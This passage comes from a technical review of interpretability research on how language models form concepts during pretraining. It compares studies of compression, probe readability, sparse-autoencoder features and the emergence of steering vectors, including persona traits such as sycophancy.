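Li and colleagues found compression even in Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, while Conklin and colleagues found that OLMo2 1B did not compress. Those results are for different models, but the studies also disagree about the same model, Pythia-6.9B. Li and colleagues found that it compresses, while Conklin and colleagues found that it keeps expanding.

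| | Li and colleagues | Conklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Final token of each text, mainly in the last layer | All tokens, averaged over layers |
| Mean subtracted | Yes | No |
| Vector length | Counts | Discarded |
| Labels | None | Current and following tokens |
| Meaning of compression | Variance concentrates in fewer directions | Directions reveal less about the input tokens |

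Both results can be correct for the same checkpoint. Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for one word and −1 for another, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the context. Training then multiplies the first coordinate by three. Effective rank falls from 2 to 1.38, which Li and colleagues would count as compression. But two representations of the same word in different contexts are now 37° apart instead of 90°, and those of different words are at least 143° apart. The words are now easier to tell apart by direction, so soft entropy would show an expansion.

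The two studies may disagree less about OLMo2 1B than they seem to. Li and colleagues mention that effective rank increased with longer pretraining in a fine-tuning experiment on checkpoints of this model. That resembles the lack of late compression in Conklin and colleagues' results, although Li and colleagues also report the three phases in OLMo-2 models generally. Computing both measures on the same layers and tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from how the measures are defined.

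### Comparing finished models

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families, using their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
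| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

For the last row, the label X was whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. Preference information predicted scores on the instruction-following benchmark (0.39), but optimality did not (0.07). In better models, a smaller share of the measured information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens before it.

These results suggest that which information a model keeps matters at least as much as how much it compresses. But models from the same family share data and methods, so the 47 models are not independent. The preference data also favour correct and relevant answers, so a model that recognises correct answers would score well on both of the measures being compared. Each model appears only once, at the end of training, so the correlations cannot show that a model improves when it compresses.

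### Effective rank after pretraining

Effective rank keeps changing when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three further stages of training.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, raised effective rank. So did direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. Li and colleagues point out that this objective resembles contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate matching from non-matching pairs and also raises effective rank in image models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, lowered effective rank.

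The contraction came with a narrower range of solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a set of competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that reinforcement learning made some solutions more likely and others rarer, but it does not show that the lower effective rank caused the change.

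Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train successive checkpoints of OLMo2 1B on a set of dialogues. Later checkpoints fitted new examples of the same kind better, but their loss on a different dataset levelled off or became slightly worse. They link this to higher effective rank, but the later checkpoints had also pretrained for longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of pretraining length.

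Conklin and colleagues found that post-training barely changed their measure of information about the input. Post-training consistently raised preference information in Llama models, but among Gemma models only the latest generation showed a clear increase. The measures therefore also change differently after pretraining, and a model's effective rank at the end of pretraining may not describe the version people use.

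### Compression across layers

If compression removed wording and kept meaning, the most compressed representations should capture meaning best. Rizwan and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing the layers of trained models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

One test used sets of three sentences, such as "The dog chased the cat", "A hound ran after the kitty" and "The cat chased the dog". The first two have the same meaning, and the third reuses the first one's words. A layer passes the test if its representations of the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third. The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the current token, and scored each layer's sentence representations on a standard collection of tasks such as classification and retrieval.

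Compression was measured by the entropy of the token representations within a prompt, which is low when those representations occupy few directions. In most models, entropy fell towards the middle layers and rose again towards the output. Around 40–60% of the way through the network, near the point of greatest compression, token identity was hardest to read from the representations. Performance on several tasks that depend on meaning was also weak there, and confusion caused by shared words was greatest. Performance recovered in later layers, after the representations had begun to expand.

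This conflicts with earlier work that found the best representations in the compressed middle layers. The pattern did not hold for reranking scores, which stayed nearly constant with depth, or for clustering scores, which generally improved. Compression may not be the cause of the dip in the middle layers, since one of the models, which lets every token attend to the whole text, showed a similar dip even though its entropy stayed roughly constant.

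The finding is also about differences between layers, not changes during training. It shows that a compressed layer can represent meaning poorly, but a model could still get better at representing meaning while its effective rank falls during training.

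## When concepts become linearly readable

Effective rank and soft entropy describe whole sets of representations, so testing whether they predict concept formation requires a separate measure of when particular concepts form. One way is to train new probes at every checkpoint and find when their selectivity rises. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. They also asked whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a concept before a probe can read it.

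### Dating twelve concepts

Five of the concepts are statistics of short token sequences, such as a token's log-probability on its own (unigram) or given the token before it (bigram). The four syntactic concepts are a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, its distance from that word, and its depth in the sentence's parse tree. The remaining three, all semantic, are the type of a named entity (person, organisation or location), the broad category of a noun, and the broad category of a verb.

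For each layer and checkpoint, Wang and colleagues trained three linear probes on the real labels and three on random ones. They dated readability to the geometric midpoint of the interval between checkpoints in which selectivity rose fastest relative to the logarithm of training time. For example, if that interval ran from step 256 to step 512, the date would be √(256 × 512) ≈ 362. Because most checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, Wang and colleagues counted two events as simultaneous if their dates differed by less than a factor of √2.

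Each concept's date is a weighted average over layers, which can be misleading. In Pythia-1B, the readability of unigram log-probability rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average falls between steps 64 and 512, when at most one layer had its fastest rise.

Scores on random labels changed very little during training, so the dates do not seem to reflect words merely becoming easier to tell apart. Two of the syntactic concepts, dependency distance and depth, had negative selectivity at every checkpoint because a word's identity is easier to read than its place in a sentence. Their selectivity still rose, so each can be given a date, but Wang and colleagues advise interpreting it cautiously.

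How readable a concept seems also depends on its definition, because a probe can score well on a complicated statistic while mostly predicting a simpler one it contains. A token's bigram log-probability is the sum of its unigram log-probability and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the previous token, which measures how much the previous token raises or lowers the token's probability. In the best layer of the fully trained Pythia-1B, probes reached an R² of 0.82 for the sum but 0.63 for the PMI. For a token's log-probability given the previous two tokens, R² was 0.76, but it was only 0.18 for the earlier token's contribution.

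### Concept Energy

A probe's weights define the directions that span its concept's subspace. A probe for C classes has C − 1 directions, and a probe for a numerical quantity has one. Concept Energy measures how strongly the next-token loss depends on these directions, compared with the directions of a probe trained on random labels.

The calculation starts with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's representation, which describes how the loss would change if each activation moved slightly. Wang and colleagues computed g at up to eight positions in each of 1,000 texts. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace, the subspace's share of the squared gradient is

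π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

A random subspace with k directions, in a representation with d dimensions, has an average share of k/d. The next step compares π with this baseline, giving a quantity called Optimization Engagement:

OE = log₂(π / (k/d)).

Finally, subtracting the value for the control probe gives

Concept Energy = OE(real labels) − OE(random labels).

Suppose a representation has four coordinates with average squared gradients of 4, 2, 1 and 1. If the real probe uses only the first coordinate, its share is 4/8, twice the 1/4 expected by chance, so its engagement is 1 bit. If the control probe uses only the last coordinate, its share is 1/8 and its engagement is −1 bit. Concept Energy is the difference, 2 bits. The chance baseline cancels out because the two probes have the same number of directions, so Concept Energy is the logarithm of the ratio between their shares.

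The measured values were smaller. From step 64 onwards in Pythia-410M, the real subspace had a median of about 30% more of the squared gradient than the control subspace for parts of speech (0.38 bits), about twice as much for unigram log-probability (1.01 bits), and about 7% more for verb categories (0.10 bits). In Pythia-1B, the real subspace had more than the control in 59% of the measurements in the first 32 steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards.

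Concept Energy squares the gradients, so opposite pushes from different tokens add up instead of cancelling. A high value therefore does not mean that training is strengthening a concept. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating the measure as evidence that the model uses the concept.

### Whether energy peaks before readability rises

In Pythia-410M, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the fastest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts and coincided with it for the other, parts of speech. In Pythia-1B, the peak came first for nine concepts, coincided for dependency relation and depth, and came slightly later for parts of speech.

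These counts depend heavily on which point of the energy curve represents the event. Wang and colleagues also tried the curve's peak and the step by which half of the positive energy had accumulated, with training time on a logarithmic scale.

| Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later than readability | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
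| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of cumulative energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Using the first peak biases the date early, because about 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak. The readability date doesn't have this bias, since it marks the fastest rise anywhere in training. The half-energy point is biased late, because energy often stays positive long after selectivity has levelled off. For unigram log-probability, energy rises again late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need continual reinforcement.

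Comparing concepts helps show where the lead is convincing. In the table, a lead of 2 means that the concept became linearly readable at twice the training step of the first energy peak.

| Concept in Pythia-410M | Lead of the first energy peak | Layers with more than one peak |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1.0 (same) | 0% |
| Dependency relation | 1.5 | 8% |
| Noun category | 1.8 | 21% |
| Named-entity type | 1.8 | 42% |
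| Trigram PMI | 2.5 | 58% |
| Unigram log-probability | 2.9 | 75% |
| Dependency depth | 3.2 | 75% |
| Trigram log-probability | 5.1 | 54% |
| Dependency distance | 6.7 | 50% |
| Bigram PMI | 6.8 | 21% |
| Bigram log-probability | 54 | 79% |
| Verb category | 59 | 54% |

The two concepts with the cleanest curves, part of speech and dependency relation, have the smallest leads. The two largest leads come from concepts whose curves often have several peaks, so an early fluctuation may have determined the measured date. Bigram PMI gives better evidence of a real lead because its curve has a single peak in most layers, and energy came first in most layers of both models under all three definitions.

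Noise is a particular problem for the five token statistics, because their probes have only one direction. Wang and colleagues estimate that a random direction in Pythia-410M varies by about 0.21 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for the 15 directions of the part-of-speech probe. Averaging over three control probes reduces this variation, but the median energy for trigram PMI was only 0.11 bits.

Using the same fitted probe to date both events could also distort their timing. To check, Wang and colleagues split the part-of-speech sentences in half, then measured energy with probes trained on one half and selectivity with probes trained on the other. In one pairing, the energy event fell at step 421 and the readability event at step 382, which count as simultaneous. The opposite pairing also gave simultaneous events, so reusing the probe did not create the timing for parts of speech. But this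 was the only concept in Pythia-410M where energy had no lead in the original analysis, so the test does not show whether the other 11 leads would remain with separate probes.

Loss sensitivity often seems to concentrate on a concept around the time the concept becomes readable, or somewhat earlier. A claim that sensitivity consistently concentrates first would be more convincing if it held under several definitions and in models outside the Pythia family.

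### Whether readability comes before behaviour

Wang and colleagues also compared readability with the model's behaviour, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. They measured readability with a probe that predicted, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. They measured behaviour by the model's accuracy on the agreement section of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, each with only one grammatical sentence.

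| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Fastest rise in selectivity | 297 |
| First clear energy peak | 357 |
| Fastest rise in BLiMP accuracy | 1,414 |

Energy and readability change at the same time under the √2 rule, so this example doesn't show energy changing first. Behaviour improved about two checkpoints later. Step 1,414 is the geometric midpoint of steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the fastest improvement could have come anywhere between them.

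Part of the gap may come from the probe's training sentences. Each has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so the last word before the verb often indicates the subject's number. A rule that uses only this word is right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, so some of the rise around step 297 may reflect information about the last word instead of the subject.

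*Learning to Read Out* gives stronger evidence for the same order, using simpler sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify the subject's number almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance.

This is possible because the model and the probe can use different directions in the final representation h. A token's score is h·w, where w is its row in the output matrix, so the choice between "are" and "is" depends on h·(w_are − w_is). Suppose h is (1, 0) after plural subjects and (−1, 0) after singular ones. A probe can recover grammatical number from the first coordinate, but if w_are − w_is is (0, 1), both verbs always get the same score. Behaviour improves when training changes the representations or the output matrix so that the two directions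 align.

To separate these causes, the researchers kept the representations fixed and swapped in output matrices from other checkpoints. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the intermediate matrices did better than chance on the step-512 representations. A slow output matrix is therefore not the whole explanation, and the representations probably had to change too.

How fast the output matrix learns can still affect the delay. The researchers trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in this matrix's learning rate, and compared a probe for how common the next token is with the model's own predictions. With a quarter of the usual learning rate, the gap between them closed by step 2,048 instead of step 1,024. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The researchers trained each model only once, and the probe did not test grammar, but the experiment shows that when a behaviour appears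 can depend on a training setting that barely changes the final loss.

However, readability sometimes develops after the related behavior. Early in training, a model's predictions approach the overall frequencies of tokens and then move away from them. Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to these frequencies at step 128. But in eight of the 14 layers with usable dates, the readability of unigram log-probability rose fastest after step 512. A model can match overall frequencies by making the same prediction for every input, without representing how common each input token is.

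### When unlabelled features appear

Probes can only date concepts that someone has chosen and labelled. Ge and colleagues used their crosscoders to follow tens of thousands of features in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features already existed in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. This date is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are steps 512 and 2,000.

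Ge and colleagues tested whether a feature's strength in the crosscoder, measured by the length of its decoder vector, reflects how readable the feature is. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict when a feature was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder vector length, so features tended to be more readable at checkpoints where their decoder vectors were longer. The probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself, which combines activations from all the checkpoints, so the test does not show that a feature matches a concept the model had at any one time.

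More complex features tended to reach full strength later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 for 100 features that a language model rated for complexity). In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction relies on information about previous tokens.

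Parts of speech and agreement became readable earlier than this, at roughly steps 300 to 500 in Pythia-410M. The probe and crosscoder results can both be right, because a probe can combine many weak signals to recover a broad category, while the crosscoder's sparsity penalty favours features that are active on few inputs.

Ge and colleagues identify a statistical learning phase, before most features form, followed by a feature learning phase. In the first phase, the model's predictions quickly approached unigram and bigram frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value that those frequencies alone allow. The researchers describe this sequence as "deeply consistent" with the information bottleneck's fitting and compression phases.

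Their geometric results fit that comparison poorly. Ge and colleagues calculated how many dimensions the features occupy, using decoder vectors wᵢ:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a value of 1, and two identical features have a value of ½ each. The total first fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The features therefore spread out during the phase that the comparison equates with compression. The study did not estimate how much information the layer had about its input.

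In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that concepts for academic subjects appear much later in training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using multiple-choice exam questions, and then applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. They kept only features whose automatically generated labels accurately predicted when the feature was active.

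Fewer than 3% of these features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 18 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points and rose by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end, it exceeded 99%. Features for physics and law were active to some extent from the first steps, while those for history and biology stayed inactive until about step 10,000.

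These dates may partly reflect changes in the model's coordinates. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those afterwards, and that the directions then kept rotating more slowly. An autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint could therefore miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint represented along a different direction. This is a more plausible explanation for the temporary 32-point fall than the model losing and relearning a third of its subjects. The early activity is also doubtful evidence of a concept, because a network cannot have learned any physics in its first few steps. Rotating the earlier activations into the final coordinates, as Sawmya and colleagues did to compare models of different sizes, would test whether the change in coordinates affected the dates.

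### When features start to affect the output

A readable feature may have no effect on what the model predicts. *Crosscoding Through Time* therefore dates features by their effect on subject–verb agreement. The researchers estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change

log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb).

They call this change the feature's indirect effect (IE). For each checkpoint c, they then computed its share of the feature's total effect across checkpoints:

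RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ|IE|.

In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Agreement accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed roughly level. The features behind it kept changing, as detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular word pieces. A probe trained for "plural subject" could therefore draw on different features at different checkpoints, even if the model's accuracy is the same at each.

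BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, had similar agreement accuracy at 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, but by the later checkpoint more of its most important features were common to several languages. The increase was largest for languages written in the Latin script. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others.

RelIE measures a feature's relative importance, so a feature with a tiny effect could still have a share near 1. The researchers reduced this problem by selecting the ten features with the strongest effects at each checkpoint. They estimated those effects from gradients, so removing a feature might not have the predicted result. People wrote the labels by reading examples.

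Ge and colleagues removed features and found that a few tens of them were enough to disrupt or recover performance on subject-verb agreement and two other tasks. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. Several of these features were the largest contributor at different points in training.

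*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured how strongly concepts affect the output distribution at eight checkpoints in each of seven models. With most of its methods for selecting concepts, the effect was larger at the end of training than at the start in three Pythia models, OLMo and ModernCamemBERT, but smaller in EuroBERT-210M. The effect also tended to move to later layers. In a study of a single layer, such as *Crosscoding Through Time*, this shift could look like a change in a concept's overall importance.

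### Features that appear early and persist

An early checkpoint would be more useful for studying the finished model if we could identify which of its features will last. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues looked for such features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features between successive checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

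Stecher and colleagues call a feature a persistent carrier if it remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, 73% of which were present by step 1,000, and Pythia-410M had 49, of which 59% were present by then. The definition favours early features, since one that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. They report that when they required stability at all six checkpoints, all the carriers were present by step 1,000, but that follows from the requirement.

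The carriers' firing patterns, meaning which tokens activated them and how strongly, were largely settled by step 1,000, but their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones and kept changing throughout training. Replacing the final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers (0.90).

Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function forms before its direction. But if all the representations rotate together, every direction changes even when the features keep the same positions relative to one another. A direction from an earlier checkpoint would then damage the output because the coordinate system has changed. Aligning the checkpoints before comparing directions would show how much of the change is specific to each feature.

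A logistic regression on six properties of features at step 1,000 predicted which features would become carriers with an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the regression ranks a random future carrier above a random other feature 80% of the time. The most useful properties were how broadly a feature fired and how far its firing pattern contained those of other features.

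That is of limited use because carriers are rare. Of the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, only 37 were future carriers. Four of the top 37 predictions were correct, a precision of 10.8%, which is 9.3 times better than chance. Even the top 370 predictions included only about 17 of the 37 carriers. Another 14 carriers appeared after step 1,000, so no ranking of the features at that step could have found them.

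Removing all the carriers raised loss more than removing a similar number of less persistent features with equally broad roles. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57 nats, with overlapping confidence intervals. In Pythia-410M, they were 0.52 and 0.14 nats, and the intervals did not overlap.

Most of this damage came from features that are hard to interpret. A language model labeled 32 of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M with high or medium confidence, using labels such as sentence openings or words about causes. Removing these 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.17. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, raised it by 0.91 nats, with a wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55.

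Average loss may understate the importance of the interpretable features, because a concept can matter a great deal on a few inputs without affecting most predictions. Still, features that persist from early in training or have a large effect on loss do not reliably represent recognisable concepts.

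## When concepts become steerable

A readable concept may not be steerable, so the point at which it becomes steerable has to be measured separately. Two studies have tracked steering through language model pretraining. In one, steering towards anger began to work about 68% of the way through, while in the other, steering towards certain character traits worked after 0.22% of pretraining.

### Emotions in CrystalCoder

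In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied CrystalCoder, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and built a new vector for each emotion at each checkpoint.

1. They used ChatGPT to write short scenarios, such as someone pushing into a queue (anger) or a friend paying a compliment (happiness). They paired 256 scenarios for the chosen emotion with scenarios for other emotions. Each prompt ended by asking how intense the emotion was.
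2. For each pair, they subtracted one representation of the final token from the other, h⁺ − h⁻.
3. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept the first direction, v.
4. While the model wrote a reply, they added 40v to the activations in its top ten layers.
5. ChatGPT rated the emotion in the reply. As a reference for a score of 10, it saw a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the final model.

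Steering towards anger had no notable effect before about 68% of pretraining, and then its effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and steering towards them was still unconvincing at the end of training.

The researchers also built vectors from correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, where they could measure the effect of steering by accuracy instead of ChatGPT's ratings. Early in training, adding these vectors lowered accuracy. The vectors began to raise accuracy 65% of the way through pretraining on one dataset, 90% on another, and 98% and 99% on the last two.

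### A concept's share of variance

She and her colleagues found a local form of compression alongside these changes. Early in pretraining, the first principal component of the differences h⁺ − h⁻ explained about as much variance as each of the next four. Later, it explained much more than the others.

A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose the concept shifts every representation by the same distance m in the same direction, and everything else that differs within a pair adds noise with variance 1 in each of 100 directions. If half the pairs are in reverse order, so that the shifts average to zero, the first component's share of the variance is

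(m² + 1) / (m² + 100).

As m increases from 0 to 5 to 10, the share rises from 1% to 21% to 51%, and the effective rank of the differences falls from 100 to 63 to 19. The differences look compressed in this example because the concept separates the scenarios more strongly, not because anything has been lost.

The order within each pair matters because ordinary PCA first subtracts the mean. If every pair had the same order, the subtraction would remove the shared shift and leave only the ways the pairs differ from one another. She and her colleagues do not mention reversing pairs or skipping the subtraction, so v may not capture the shared shift.

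*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares datasets on finished models and finds that steering works better when the activation differences point in similar directions across pairs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent correlation between steerability and how well the two sets of activations separate, after controlling for major confounders. A growing first component could reflect either more similar directions or better separation.

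A rise in the first component's share could also reflect compression of the whole model. If all representations concentrate in fewer directions, that share will rise even for pairs of scenarios chosen at random. Subtracting the share for random pairs would isolate the part specific to the concept, much as selectivity corrects a probe's accuracy.

### How far to trust the 68% date

She and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before steering it, because the base model's replies were rarely meaningful. In their example, it answered an insult with what looks like a music review. The 68% date therefore applies to fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints. The same fine-tuning may help later checkpoints more and may strengthen the direction that steering uses. The amount of fine-tuning is also unclear. The paper says a tenth of the dialogue data was used, which would be about 46 million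 tokens, but the listed settings (260 steps of four sequences, each up to 512 tokens) allow only about half a million.

The fixed steering strength is another problem. Adding 40v moves the activations by the same distance at every checkpoint, but the length of the activations can change during training. This push would be 40% of the length of an activation with length 100, but only 10% of one with length 400. A push that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong produces nonsense, so either could make a steerable concept look unsteerable. The paper also gives the strength for this model family as 40 in the method but about 10 in the discussion of limitations.

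The response to steering can also change abruptly. In one CrystalChat example, adding the happiness vector at strength 40 to the top seven layers produced a question about why the user was upset. Adding it to the top eleven produced an exuberant declaration of friendship. A vector that improved gradually during training could therefore cause a sudden jump in the ratings.

ChatGPT's ratings may favor checkpoints that write more like the finished model, because that model wrote the reference reply. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, but She and colleagues caution that some of the earlier gains may come from pretraining itself.

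The model was also improving more generally around this time, so better steering may have been part of a broader change. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, stayed between 40.9% and 43.2% from 21% to 70% of the way through pretraining, then reached 45.8% by 78%. The evidence that emotions become steerable at different times is stronger than the evidence for exactly when anger does, because all six emotions were tested with the same checkpoints, fine-tuning and steering strength.

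### Character traits in OLMo-3

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) avoided two of these problems. They steered 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B without fine-tuning them, and they scaled the push to each checkpoint's average activation length. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

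A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers asked it to continue a story. For example, a prompt described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, then began a sentence about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A language model judged whether each continuation was coherent and showed the intended trait. The researchers kept the continuations that passed and subtracted the average activations for one trait from the average for the other.

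The first vectors that steered the model came from a checkpoint 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The traits differed in timing, as the emotions had in CrystalCoder. The effect for "evil" levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while "humorous" was barely steerable at the end of pretraining. In Apertus-8B, another open model, steering worked at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through.

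These early effects show only partial control. Even on the finished OLMo-3 base model, the "evil" vector raised the average score by only 11 points out of 100, from 1.5, on prompts of the kind used to extract it. The study also relied on a language model as judge, although the judge's ratings agreed well with human ratings, and a second judge model led to nearly the same vectors.

The direction kept changing after it first worked for steering. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, compared with near 0 for unrelated directions in such a large space. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant model.

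The method cannot detect whether steering works before prompting does, because it builds each vector from text in which the model already expresses the trait. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or did not show the trait, so no vector could be extracted. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore treat 0.22% as the latest point by which the vectors formed. Their result still shows that steering does not always lag far behind prompting. Once vectors could be extracted, those from checkpoints that rarely expressed a trait could steer as strongly as later ones.

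### Interventions that work before prompts

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, reported the opposite order in a small image generator. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether it could generate small blue circles, which were not in the training data. A small network, the embedding module, converted a vector specifying colour and size into a form the generator could use.

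In five training runs, the ordinary request began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in others. The researchers then changed the embedded request h directly:

h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large.

This adds more of the "blue" component and removes some of the "large" component. With this change, all five runs could produce small blue circles from about step 6,000.

The result supports the claim that interventions can work earlier in training than prompts, with some qualifications. The intervention changed the encoded request rather than acting deep inside the image generator. An exaggerated request for blue also worked from about step 6,000 without any intervention, so the model could already respond to some prompts, though not to ordinary ones. The comparison also favoured the alternatives to ordinary prompts, because the researchers tried four values each of α and β and reported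 the best of five exaggerated requests.

The test also used a combination the model had not seen in training. It had seen blue circles and small circles separately, so step 6,000 marks when it could combine the two properties, not when it learned either one.

Park and colleagues suggest that the image generator learned to produce the combination before the embedding module learned to convert requests for it into the right input. To test this, they inserted the final embedding module into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions, but in others they did not.

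The delay was longer in an experiment with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, the model still did not produce women with hats, a combination missing from its training data, when given ordinary prompts. Interventions had already become much more successful at around 500,000 steps.

### How both orders can occur

| | CrystalCoder | OLMo-3-7B | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What steering should produce | An emotion | A character trait | A new combination of colour and size |
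| Fine-tuned before steering | Yes | No | No |
| Strength | The same at every checkpoint | Scaled to activation length | Several values tried |
| Steering first works | About 68% of pretraining for anger | 0.22% of pretraining | About step 6,000 |
| Prompting first works | Earlier than steering | Needed before steering can be tested | About step 8,000, in some runs |

Prompting and steering both move a model's representation, but they can fail for different reasons. Suppose a model's later layers express a concept whenever the representation moves at least 1 unit along a direction u. An ordinary prompt that moves it by only 0.6 fails, but adding a vector of length 2 along u succeeds. Park and colleagues' model may have been in this state between steps 6,000 and 8,000.

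Now suppose that the prompt moves the representation by 1.2 units along u, so prompting succeeds, but the extracted vector v has a cosine of only 0.2 with u. Adding a vector of length 2 along v then moves the representation only 0.4 units along u, so steering fails. Increasing the length to 5 would reach the threshold, but it would also move the representation 4.9 units in other directions, which could spoil the output. This may have happened in CrystalCoder before 68% of pretraining, when the emotion vectors that She and colleagues extracted were noisy.

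So neither order holds in general. Prompting depends on how well the model turns words into the right internal state, and steering depends on how well the researcher's vector matches a direction that later layers respond to.

### Why readable concepts can fail to steer

A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, but a steering vector has to change what the rest of the network computes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether a concept's alignment with the output predicts how well steering works. Billa measured alignment with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate layer. The alignment score is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first.

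For 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible types of answer, Billa compared the highest alignment score in any layer with the largest increase in a chosen answer's probability from steering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 across five finished models. Naming a country's continent had an alignment score of about 0.7, and steering raised the chosen answer's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Tasks about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

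A model's preference between two answers, such as "is" and "are", depends on the difference between their rows in the output matrix. Steering the final representation at right angles to that difference cannot change the preference, however easily the concept can be read from the representation.

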